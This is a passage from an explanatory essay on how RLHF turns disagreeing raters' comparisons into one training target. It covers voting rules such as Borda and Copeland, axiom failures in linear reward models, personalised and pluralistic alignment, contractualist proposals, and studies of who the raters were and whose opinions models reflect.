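Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common, since language models often produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, and report a proof that adding near-copies then hardly affects the scores. The proof assumes that two almost identical answers do almost equally well in every comparison, including against each other. This assumption fails for B and C because everyone notices the repeated warnings. Halving the weight of B and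 C relative to A would still leave B ranked first. A wins only if C makes up less than 2 percent of the answers the developer samples.

The raters could also change the result by misreporting. If the 51 claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda scores would be 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, so A, their favourite, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport. Dai and Fleisig think this matters less when there are very many possible answers and the outcome is a scoring function rather than a single winner. They are probably right about paid contractors who don't know how the developer will use a given comparison. Misreporting would matter more in a public consultation, where organised groups know what is at stake.

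### Majority labels produce a different winner

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, because they assume the minority judgments are noise. In the climbing example, the data would record that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, but not the margins. Halpern and colleagues explain that training on such labels applies the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

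This follows from the Borda theorem under the same assumptions, once every share above one half is rounded up to 100 percent and every share below it is rounded down to zero. The rounded labels are so one-sided that the fit needs a penalty on large scores to have a minimum. This rounding requires enough raters for each pair to establish a majority, which most of the InstructGPT comparisons did not have.

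The majority vote reverses the result for A and B, though an engineer could easily see it as routine data cleaning. Using it also means taking a side in a disagreement that goes back to Condorcet and Borda, about whether an option that beats each of the others should win. Under Copeland's rule, the 49 raters get the answer they like least, and a 51 percent majority counts for as much as a unanimous vote.

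### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can have any score. Real reward models must score answers that no rater has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the text. Changing one answer's score then changes the scores of others. Under this restriction, training can violate even Arrow's unanimity condition.

Ge and colleagues proved this for *linear* reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Their counterexample uses two features, which could be the amount of detail in an answer and its warmth. There are three answers:

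- P has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth.
- Q has 1 unit of each.
- R has none of either.

Suppose answers P, Q and R have 2, 1 and 0 units of detail. Sixty raters like detail and warmth equally, so they rank the answers P, Q, R. The other 40 dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them R, Q, P. Each neighbouring pair splits the raters 60 to 40, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. A model can produce this spacing by rewarding detail and ignoring warmth, because the amounts of detail are also evenly spaced.

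We can now add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of R has 0.01 units less detail than R and 0.02 units more warmth. All 100 raters prefer it to R, the 60 because it gains more warmth than it loses in detail, and the 40 because it has less detail. But if the copies are close enough to the originals, they barely affect the fit. The model still rewards detail and gives almost no weight to warmth, so it scores the copy lower than R.

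The theorem assumes that the raters' preferences are linear in the same features and that the data cover every pair of answers. It applies to the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses. These methods also fail a second test, *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward model to produce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences have no cycles and the model can produce that ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that the published proof contains a wrong value, but that the theorem still holds once the value is corrected.

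*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can fail even with a more flexible model, in which the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer, fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. The theorems assume fixed features and a strictly convex loss that meets some further technical conditions. The polynomial counterexample needs more answers as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to larger networks, including the transformers that developers use.

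These results show that the failure is possible but don't show that it is common. Large pools of raters are also rarely unanimous about anything. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem is more pressing when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. One answer could then be judged more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another and still receive a lower reward.

Developers have several ways to reduce the risk. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, the differences between answers are equally large, and at least two voters have distinct preferences. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even then, but they doubt that it is always desirable, because it would require the whole model to switch to a group's preferences when that group grows from 49 to 51 percent. Ge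 and colleagues designed an alternative rule that satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency in their setting. Nasipuri and colleagues tested a method that penalises a linear model for overruling unanimous or majority preferences. On one set of real judgments, it produced about 16 percent fewer violations than the usual fit, which suggests that at least one of the two kinds of violation occurs outside constructed examples.

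### How much people care

Whether B or A is better for the 100 raters depends on how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another, which their comparisons don't record. Suppose each rater could give every answer a value between 0 and 1, and that these values meant the same for everyone. The rankings from the climbing example fit both of the following cases.

| | Values for 51 raters (A, B, C) | Values for 49 raters (A, B, C) | Average for A | Average for B |
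|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 51 care more | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The 49 care more | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

If every rater reliably picks the answer she values more, the two cases produce identical data, and training gives B the top score in both. That result is good where the 49 care more and bad where the 51 do. The data don't record how much each rater cares, and neither did the customers' feedback in the admissions example.

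Halpern and colleagues explain that collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose the probability that a rater picks one answer over another is a function of the difference between the values she gives them. Unless that function is linear, two populations can have the same overall win rates but different average values, even with only two answers and unlimited data. The earlier example of one unsure rater and a hundred settled ones is such a case.

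They also report bounds on the possible loss, assuming at least three answers, values between 0 and 1, and raters who choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by a number η. When η is large, a rater nearly always picks the answer she values more, even if the difference is tiny, so her choices reveal little about how large the difference is. If nothing penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, reward training can then pick an answer whose average value is lower than the best answer's by a factor of about η or more, though the factor grows no faster than η². If each rater makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a worst-case factor below about η/2.

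Some remedies require little extra data. Under certain assumptions about how people's preferences vary, developers can recover the distribution of preferences in the population from just two comparisons per rater, as long as they record which comparisons came from the same person. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly she feels. But however much data developers collect, someone still has to decide how to compare one person's annoyance with another's safety.

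### A mixture instead of a winner

If the majority's preferences form a cycle, any single ranking of the answers contradicts the majority on at least one pair. A developer can avoid ranking the answers by training the model to give several of them, each with a certain probability. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2024) proposes a method of this kind. Two models answer the same prompt in a game that rewards each for producing the answer more raters would prefer. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

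In a new group of 100 raters, 30 rank three answers A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, 30 rank them C, A, B, and 10 rank them C, B, A. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The Borda scores are 0.45 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.55 for C, so hard training on a reward model would produce C nearly every time, although 60 raters prefer B to C. The equilibrium gives B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. Any single answer wins exactly half its comparisons against that mixture.

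Halpern and colleagues note that, for a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, this is an old voting method called a *maximal lottery*. Under the same assumptions as their bounds on lost value, it achieves the best possible worst-case factor, about η/2. Near-copies of an answer can disturb it, although exact copies don't.

When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery is no better for minorities. In the earlier example, where A beats B and C by 51 to 49, it selects A every time, so the 49 never get a warning. In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this outcome less extreme.

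A mixture also fits Buchanan's view better than a ranking does, because it doesn't attribute to the raters an order of preference they lack, and it allows different answers to be given at different times. The climber may still object that chance determined whether she got a warning. That seems harmless for an answer about tone, but she could reasonably want the company to choose one answer when it could affect whether she gets home safely.

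### Choosing the rule

The same comparisons can thus produce a model that warns the climber, one that doesn't, or one that sometimes does, depending on how the developer processes them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer could make this choice deliberately if each person's values are a weighted sum of known features and the developer can estimate those values for each person or group. The developer can then state a social aim and work out how to train for it. For example, it could maximise total benefit, with or without a limit on the harm to any individual or group. It could also use a *random dictatorship*, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences decide, so that nobody gains by misreporting their own.

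The raters could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that vote too. Clubs avoid this regress because their members join under an existing constitution that they can amend. Raters and users have no such constitution, and the developer chooses the rule, often by adopting the standard loss function.

Even so, the company can answer the climber's complaint better by treating the aggregate as the result of a voting rule than by appealing to what people want. It can tell her which rule it used, how she would have fared under another, and why it thinks a compromise is worth more than a narrow majority in a case like hers. She can dispute each of these points, though even a better rule would not give the company the authority to hold the vote.

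## Proposals without a single collective subject

The climber's complaint arose because one model gives everybody the same answer. If she had a model that left out warnings and a nervous beginner had one that included them, neither would need to outvote the other. Some researchers have therefore stopped looking for a group whose preference a model could follow. Some of them store more about individuals or groups than a single score can hold, while others replace preferences with standards that people could accept for their own reasons.

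### A model for each user

The most direct proposal is to train a model to follow whoever is using it, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends in its title. The difficulty is that one user makes too few comparisons to train a reward model from scratch. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, divide the work between the user and the pool. Everyone's comparisons together determine a short list of features, ψ(y), that describes any answer y. Each user i then needs only a list of weights, θᵢ, and her score for an answer is the weighted sum of its features:

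rᵢ(y) = θᵢ · ψ(y)

Suppose the features are detail and warnings. The climber weights detail at 1 and warnings at -1, while the beginner weights them at 1 and 2. An answer with two units of detail and no warning scores 2 for both. Adding one warning lowers the climber's score to 1 and raises the beginner's to 4. The features in a real system usually don't have clear names like these.

If users supply too little data even for this, Park and colleagues sort them into clusters and fit one set of weights to each cluster. These weights are based on more data than one person supplies, but they fit each member less exactly. Park and colleagues also prove how much data both methods need, assuming that every user's true score has this form and that users' weights differ enough to cover all the features.

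Recent tests suggest that models still predict individual tastes poorly. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76 percent accuracy in all three subject areas. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict people's ratings of personalised answers produced scores with a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings (1 would mean that both ranked the answers in the same order). These models were small, but much stronger models used as judges, such as GPT-5.4, did about equally well. Trained annotators also agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the problem may be that strangers are poor judges of what suits someone else. The paper suggests that the user should ideally be the judge.

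The user is the obvious candidate to answer for a personal target, but she endorses it only if she has adopted it. A climber who switches warnings off has made a decision that she can explain and reverse. If the model infers from her past choices that she dislikes warnings, the company has a statistic about her, as it did about the raters, rather than her endorsement.

Her preferences may also conflict over time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people's preferences change as they learn, adapt to their circumstances or take up a new way of life. A system that serves only her current preferences might gain from making them easier to satisfy. If it combines her past, present and future preferences instead, someone has to choose the weights, just as they would when combining the preferences of different people.

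### Several answers instead of one

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways one model can represent people who disagree. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

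The 100 settled raters, of whom 73 prefer answer A without a warning and 27 prefer B with one, show how these differ.

| Form of pluralism | What the climber receives | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The route, with the reasons for and against going alone | Which views are reasonable |
| Steerable | An answer from the perspective she specifies | Which perspectives are allowed |
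| Distributional | A 73 percent of the time and B 27 percent | Which population to match |

A distributionally pluralistic model preserves the split in people's preferences that Nash learning, or training hard toward a reward model, would erase. This is useful to a researcher who wants to try out a survey on a simulated population, but less so to a climber, since chance would decide whether the climber got a warning. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

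A close overall match can also hide serious errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, with 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choosing the first of two options. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts an even split overall. A developer who claims to represent a country's disagreements therefore has to check each group separately, and small groups may have too few respondents for a reliable check.

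Steering has a similar weakness, because a model can change its answers a great deal without becoming more accurate. A model asked to answer as an elderly farmer may produce a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing its answers with those of real members of the group, including on questions where the group hardly differs from everyone else. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one domain, models meant to follow an organisation's policy made about equally accurate decisions even though their decision processes differed greatly in how closely they matched the policy. Checking only the decisions would have missed this difference.

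Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Overton pluralism directly in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They asked 1,208 participants, chosen to be representative of the United States, to rate how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. They then grouped the participants by opinion and counted the share of groups that felt represented. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, so a typical answer left out more than half of the groups. Newer models may do better, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) already describes a method for training a single small model to present several perspectives, without a separate model for each community.

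According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that answers which looked more politically neutral tended to represent somewhat fewer views. Following the user's beliefs can also make answers less representative. In experiments reported in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models covered the opinions in real online discussions less well once a user had revealed what she believed. A company that promises an assistant that is both personal and balanced may find that personalizing it makes it less balanced.

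### Separate scores, combined in the open

Sometimes a developer can release only one model, or wants one policy for everybody. For these cases, Park and colleagues propose estimating each person's scores first, then combining them by a rule the developer has chosen and stated. Ordinary reward training combines people's preferences inside the loss function, where few people notice it.

Suppose the 73 raters value A at 1 and B at 0.6, while the other 27 value A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. A has the higher average, 0.78 to B's 0.68. But if the developer wants whichever group is worse off to do as well as possible, it should choose B, because the worse-off group gets 0.6 under B and only 0.2 under A. The developer can tell both groups which rule it used, and the losing group can see what the other rule would have given it.

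These values are hard to obtain because the comparisons don't supply a common scale. Raising all of one group's scores by ten points wouldn't change how well they fit its choices, but under the second rule that group would then look well off whatever happened.

The company also has to decide what counts as a group. Wu and Bodhwani note that if all groups have equal weight, splitting one in two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Clusters that an algorithm finds may predict comparisons well without corresponding to any community. Their members may not know that they belong to one, in which case they can't object to its weight unless the company tells them.

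Raters who know the rule for combining their preferences may exaggerate them. Park and colleagues design a scheme in which raters state how strongly they favour each answer and bear a cost that depends on what they report. Raters then do best by reporting honestly, provided that they care about the outcome and the cost as Park and colleagues assume.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even a fair combination of preferences is the wrong target. They argue that a rater who compares two answers is usually judging how good each one is as an answer from an assistant, rather than saying which she would like to receive, because her instructions ask which is more helpful, truthful or harmless. On this view, developers who use RLHF are already training models to meet standards, and the raters' choices are evidence of what those standards require.

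If that is right, counting votes can give seriously wrong results. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, their comparisons will favour answers that contain it, even though the standard they were asked to apply forbids it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom a harm would affect most, partly because those people often know more about it. They also imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that could reproduce copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, which would be good evidence about what they enjoy but poor evidence about whether the model should do it.

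The right standards depend on what a system is for. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as an ideal assistant would: admit when it is unsure what a person wants, avoid pretending that a hard choice has an obvious answer, respect the values behind a request, and refuse to harm others. Such an assistant might tell the climber once about a danger she may not know of, then leave the decision to her. That policy could be right even if most raters preferred three warnings or none.

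Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards. They favour *contractualism*, the view that rules get their authority from fair agreement, and lean toward the demanding version, in which a rule must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. People who would never agree on how to rank all possible outcomes might still agree on a few rules for assistants. Because negotiating every decision would be far too slow, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate what a fair negotiation would produce, using methods that need fewer resources.

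People may fail to agree even on a few rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where a system hardly affects anyone else, its users don't have to agree. Where it does affect others, they suggest, developers could follow the rules that people *would* agree to. This second suggestion has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, because people can't be held to an agreement they never made. Hypothetical agreement works better for filling gaps in an actual agreement, as courts do with contracts, than for replacing one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem aware of the problem, writing that if AI is to follow standards we would collectively endorse, "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them".

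### The same principle for different reasons

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, offers a way for people to endorse a target together without forming a group agent or sharing a morality. He argues that the task is to find principles that would be a fair choice for people who will go on disagreeing, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so building it in would impose one set of values on people who reject it.

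Gabriel's main answer uses the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's leading example is human rights. One person supports them because she thinks life is sacred, another because he sees them as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they have proved good at preventing suffering. Each person can defend the principle with their own reasons, so all the endorsement comes from individuals, as Brandom's account requires. If they also know that the others accept the principle, they have what List calls a common attitude.

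Gabriel is cautious about how much agreement exists. Rights against violence have wide support but give little guidance on what an assistant should do in most conversations. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. He also discusses a review of 84 sets of AI principles, which found that they converged on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. However, the documents disagreed about what these words require. Two people who both want AI to be "fair" may not agree if one is thinking of biased procedures and the other of how wealth is distributed. The largest share of the documents came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

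Where no consensus exists, Gabriel considers what people would choose behind Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. This hypothetical choice can show that a principle is fair, but not that anyone has accepted it. He therefore also considers votes and public debate, which can make principles binding because people have actually endorsed them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes inclusive discussion a condition of any valuable consensus, because people have a right to speak about technology that affects them and because nobody has a monopoly on the truth.

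### Learning norms from whoever enforces them

A model could also learn a community's norms as a new employee does, by watching what people object to. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue that models will have to learn this way, because norms are too numerous and change too quickly for developers to specify in advance, and they test whether current language models can do so.

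In their experiment, three AI agents answer difficult exam questions, read each other's reasoning, and answer again. Two of them already follow a norm that the third, a newcomer, doesn't know. The experiment uses 48 deliberately silly norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", so that no model could have learned them from its training data. If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the other two answer only "No response." The newcomer does better on the questions when it can read the others' reasoning, so it has a reason to work out the norm.

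Newcomers that only kept a record of the last ten debates answered fewer than 30 percent of the questions correctly, even when they ran on a frontier model such as Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that rewrites the newcomer's message before it is sent. One version first tries to state the rule, and another compares messages that the group accepted with ones that it refused. These additions helped a lot, but the results varied widely with the type of norm and the model.

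The next experiment gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm was to include a symbol, and the agents also had habits such as using the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer described the rule as requiring the symbol and all the habits. In general, the newcomers that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits. Comparing accepted with refused messages reduced the copying but did not end it.

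Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words, telling the newcomer about the limit, and giving the other agents long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models mostly kept copying, which left them too few words for the answer and the norm. With the component that had worked best, which ran on Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

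The experiment used one newcomer, a group of two and one set of questions. Models may cope better with norms such as politeness, which appear in their training data. But the experiment isolates Brandom's distinction between a regular pattern of behaviour and a norm, whose violations other people treat as mistakes. The newcomers made little use of the refusals, which were evidence of this difference.

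A model that passed the test perfectly would have learned only which norms are enforced. In the experiment, the researchers chose the norm and instructed the agents to refuse. On a climbing forum, a few moderators might delete every post that criticises a popular guide. A model that learned to avoid such criticism would have identified the enforced norm correctly, but this would not be evidence that most members endorse the norm or that it makes climbers safer. Wynn and colleagues note that enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. Their approach doesn't require an aggregate of preferences, but developers then have to decide whose sanctions a model should learn from.

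### Who sets the limits

Whichever of these designs a company adopts, some behaviour has to be the same for everyone. A model should refuse to explain how to poison a reservoir, even to a user whose profile shows that he likes frank answers. Sorensen and colleagues want models to be steerable only within an acceptable range. A critic can object that this brings back the collective subject, because someone has to decide what "we" will not allow, and the people who disagree can't opt out.

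Advocates of personalisation can answer that the limits need to cover only harm to other people, as John Stuart Mill argued for the law. This removes much from dispute, including tone, length and perhaps the warnings given to an adult climber. But people disagree about what counts as harm to others. For example, a rescue team may have to go up after the climber, and instructions for opening a lock help both its owner and a burglar. An assistant that tells each user her political opinions are right may do no noticeable harm in any one conversation while making public debate worse for everybody.

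Gabriel's overlapping consensus gives a better answer for the clearest cases. Nearly everyone can endorse a ban on helping with mass poisoning, for religious, legal or practical reasons, so a developer who enforces it isn't imposing a controversial morality. The consensus ends at about the point where users start to complain. Many complain about restrictions on lock-picking help, for example, while few object to the ban on poisoning.

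Perhaps users could choose between companies with different limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope for many AI systems that serve different purposes but all respect negotiated constraints. Choice works well when a bad decision mainly hurts the person who made it, but it doesn't protect third parties, because a burglar can go to the company with the loosest rules. And users can choose only among the limits that companies offer.

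These replies show that far less of a model's behaviour needs a common answer than using a single reward score suggests. Where a common answer is needed, the developer or a government still sets the limits and has to defend them, and a user's freedom to adjust everything else doesn't show that she accepts those limits. The pool of raters also influences what she can adjust within them. In Park and colleagues' design, each user in effect chooses her own weights, but everyone's comparisons determine which features those weights apply to. If hardly any raters cared about the difference between a warning that informs and one that patronises, the model may have no feature for it, and a climber who cares about it has no weight to adjust.

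## Whose judgments the training data contain

Even when users can adjust their own assistants, the raters' comparisons help determine which adjustments are possible. People who object to a model's behaviour therefore often ask who the raters were, and a common remedy is to make the pool of raters more "representative". That word has at least three meanings, and a pool can be representative in one sense but not the others.

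### Resembling people and acting for them

A pool of annotators can represent a population by matching its make-up, with the same proportions of women, pensioners, graduates and so on. It can also represent the population's range of views, by including someone who holds each significant opinion. Or it can have the authority to speak for the population, because the population gave it that job and can take it away.

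A representative sample of a population can still leave out some of its groups. If 1 percent of a country's adults belong to a small religious minority, a random sample of 100 adults has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. A panel with one member from each of the country's religions would include the minority, but it wouldn't reflect each religion's share of the population.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), distinguished "standing for" people, which someone can do by resembling them, from "acting for" them. A lawyer has the authority to act for her client without resembling him. A sample matched to the census resembles a country, but nobody in the country appointed its members or can dismiss them. A developer that recruits such a sample gets a better estimate of what people think, but it has not obtained anyone's permission. The developer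 also has to decide which population the sample should resemble, which raises Brandom's question of who counts as a member.

### The contractors behind InstructGPT

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that 21 of OpenAI's early raters answered a voluntary survey, and that they had varied backgrounds but were more likely to be white and American. Two years later, 19 of the roughly 40 InstructGPT raters answered a similar survey. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and almost 90 percent had a university degree. Filipino and Bangladeshi raters together made up 44 percent of respondents, or about eight people. Casper and colleagues later described the whole pool as roughly half Filipino and Bangladeshi, although about half of the pool hadn't answered the survey.

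OpenAI chose raters by screening applicants and did not try to match any population's make-up. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups", and said they could not legally hire by demographic criteria. They tested how often applicants agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cutoff of 75 percent agreement. They also graded applicants' answers to delicate prompts and asked them which cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

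This was meant to cover a range of views by hiring people who knew about other people's views. It could work, but a rater who feels able to recognise what offends Muslims may not be Muslim, and the test didn't involve asking Muslims whether she was right. Selecting for agreement with the researchers could also have removed applicants with unusual views. However, a second group of raters from the same suppliers, who took no screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters (77 percent versus 73 percent of the time). Screening is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the raters agreed as much as they did.

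The prompts came from a narrow group too. Most were from customers who tried OpenAI's models on its website, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. More than 96 percent of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim that they, their raters or their customers were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train a system whose trade-offs everyone would endorse.

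### Comparing a model's opinions with the public's

Researchers can also look in a model's answers for signs of whose views it reflects. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model gave each option and compared these with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

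Their score depends on how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. Suppose four options run from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always chooses the next option, "a fair amount", is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. A model that always chooses "not at all" scores 0, and one that matches the group exactly scores 1.

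All 60 groups were closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Training on human feedback did not close the gap. OpenAI's newest model in the study, text-davinci-003, matched the public less well than davinci, which was trained only on internet text.

| Group of respondents | davinci (no human feedback) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
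| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Human feedback moved liberal and wealthy people up the ranking of groups that models matched best, but text-davinci-003 matched all four groups, including liberals, less well than davinci did. It had lost the range of views within the groups it resembled most, and typically gave more than 99 percent of the probability to a single option. For example, it almost always approved of Joe Biden, although many liberals had doubts about him. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as close to a caricature.

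Santurkar and colleagues noticed a similarity between these results and the InstructGPT raters, who were young and well educated. But they warned that their method can't recover the make-up of a rater pool, because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial systems or details of the workers. The instructions, the prompts and the original internet text could all have contributed. Every model matched people aged 65 and over poorly, including models trained without human feedback, so a shortage of older raters can't be the whole explanation.

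The models are now several generations old, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model writes in conversation. Matching the public perfectly wouldn't necessarily be desirable, since it would reproduce the public's prejudices.

### Recording who gave each rating

To find out whether the choice of raters matters, researchers need to know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to an anonymous profile of the rater. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, although the researchers encouraged them to raise values and controversies. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

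The dataset includes a UK and a US sample, which were meant to match the census by age, ethnicity and gender but departed from it somewhat. The dataset as a whole leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often participants preferred each one's answers, and the ranking depended on which participants they counted. The model palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

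In one simulation, researchers let a panel of participants choose the model it rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger representative panels usually chose better than smaller ones. Panels of 100 men made choices that suited the US sample as a whole less well than those of 100 representative participants. The choices of panels of 100 white participants seemed to suit the whole US sample better than those of representative panels, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have had a reason to prefer the all-white panel.

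Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others. A perfectly representative sample would have recorded this disagreement accurately, but if a developer could release only one model, it would still not have been most people's first choice.

Participants differed in their questions as well as their ratings. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. The topic also affected how the models ranked. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies and poorly when participants could ask about anything, while claude-2 did the opposite. Including the right people therefore doesn't ensure that a dataset covers the right topics.

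*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined conversations in which users made claims in Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) and an older collection, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Factual matters dominated in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment contained more about morality, relationships and how users see themselves. Ratings of factual answers, whoever gives them, are weak evidence of how people want an assistant to talk about a divorce.

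### Do demographic groups disagree?

Matching a pool to the census helps only if the census categories are related to people's judgments, which they sometimes are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which raters' beliefs and identities affected which texts they called toxic. It also cites a finding that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

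*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, reports that raters of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally likely to choose actions that showed a given trait. Its 550 raters read descriptions of situations and chose the better of two actions. Ten raters judged each situation, for a total of about 23,000 judgments. Correcting the pool's balance of ages would hardly have changed the overall results, although similar averages across groups can hide disagreements about particular situations.

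People may also disagree in ways that no census category captures. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a small check in which seven raters compared 23 pairs of answers. For some pairs, the raters agreed about the overall preference as little as 40 percent of the time, but their agreement about specific attributes of the answers never fell below 58 percent. Perhaps they saw similar qualities in the answers but valued them differently. Nearly all the pairs were chosen because AI judges had disagreed about them, so the check can't show how common this is.

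*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that the same rater's judgments can change with her working conditions. If that effect is large, two pools of raters with identical backgrounds could produce different training targets because one pool worked worse shifts.

### Reweighting a lopsided pool

A developer whose rater pool has the wrong proportions can give some raters more weight. Suppose it asks 100 raters whether an assistant should describe a solo climbing route without a warning. Group X supplies 80 of the raters, and 70 percent of them approve. Group Y supplies the other 20, and 30 percent approve. With 56 approvals from X and 6 from Y, the raw approval rate is 62 percent.

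If the population is half X and half Y, each rater's weight is her group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool:

- Each X rater counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a person, so the 56 approvals count as 35.
- Each Y rater counts as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 people, so the 6 approvals count as 15.

The weighted approval rate is 50 percent. Weighting could change the model's behaviour by much more than 12 percentage points. If the developer treats approval as a preference for the answer without a warning, the raw data give that answer a lead of about 0.49 in the fitted scores. With β at 5, a model that started out giving the two answers equally often would leave out the warning 92 percent of the time after training on the raw data, and half the time after training on the weighted data.

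Model evaluations use similar corrections. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduces HUMAINE, an evaluation that recruits people by demographic group and then adjusts the results to census data.

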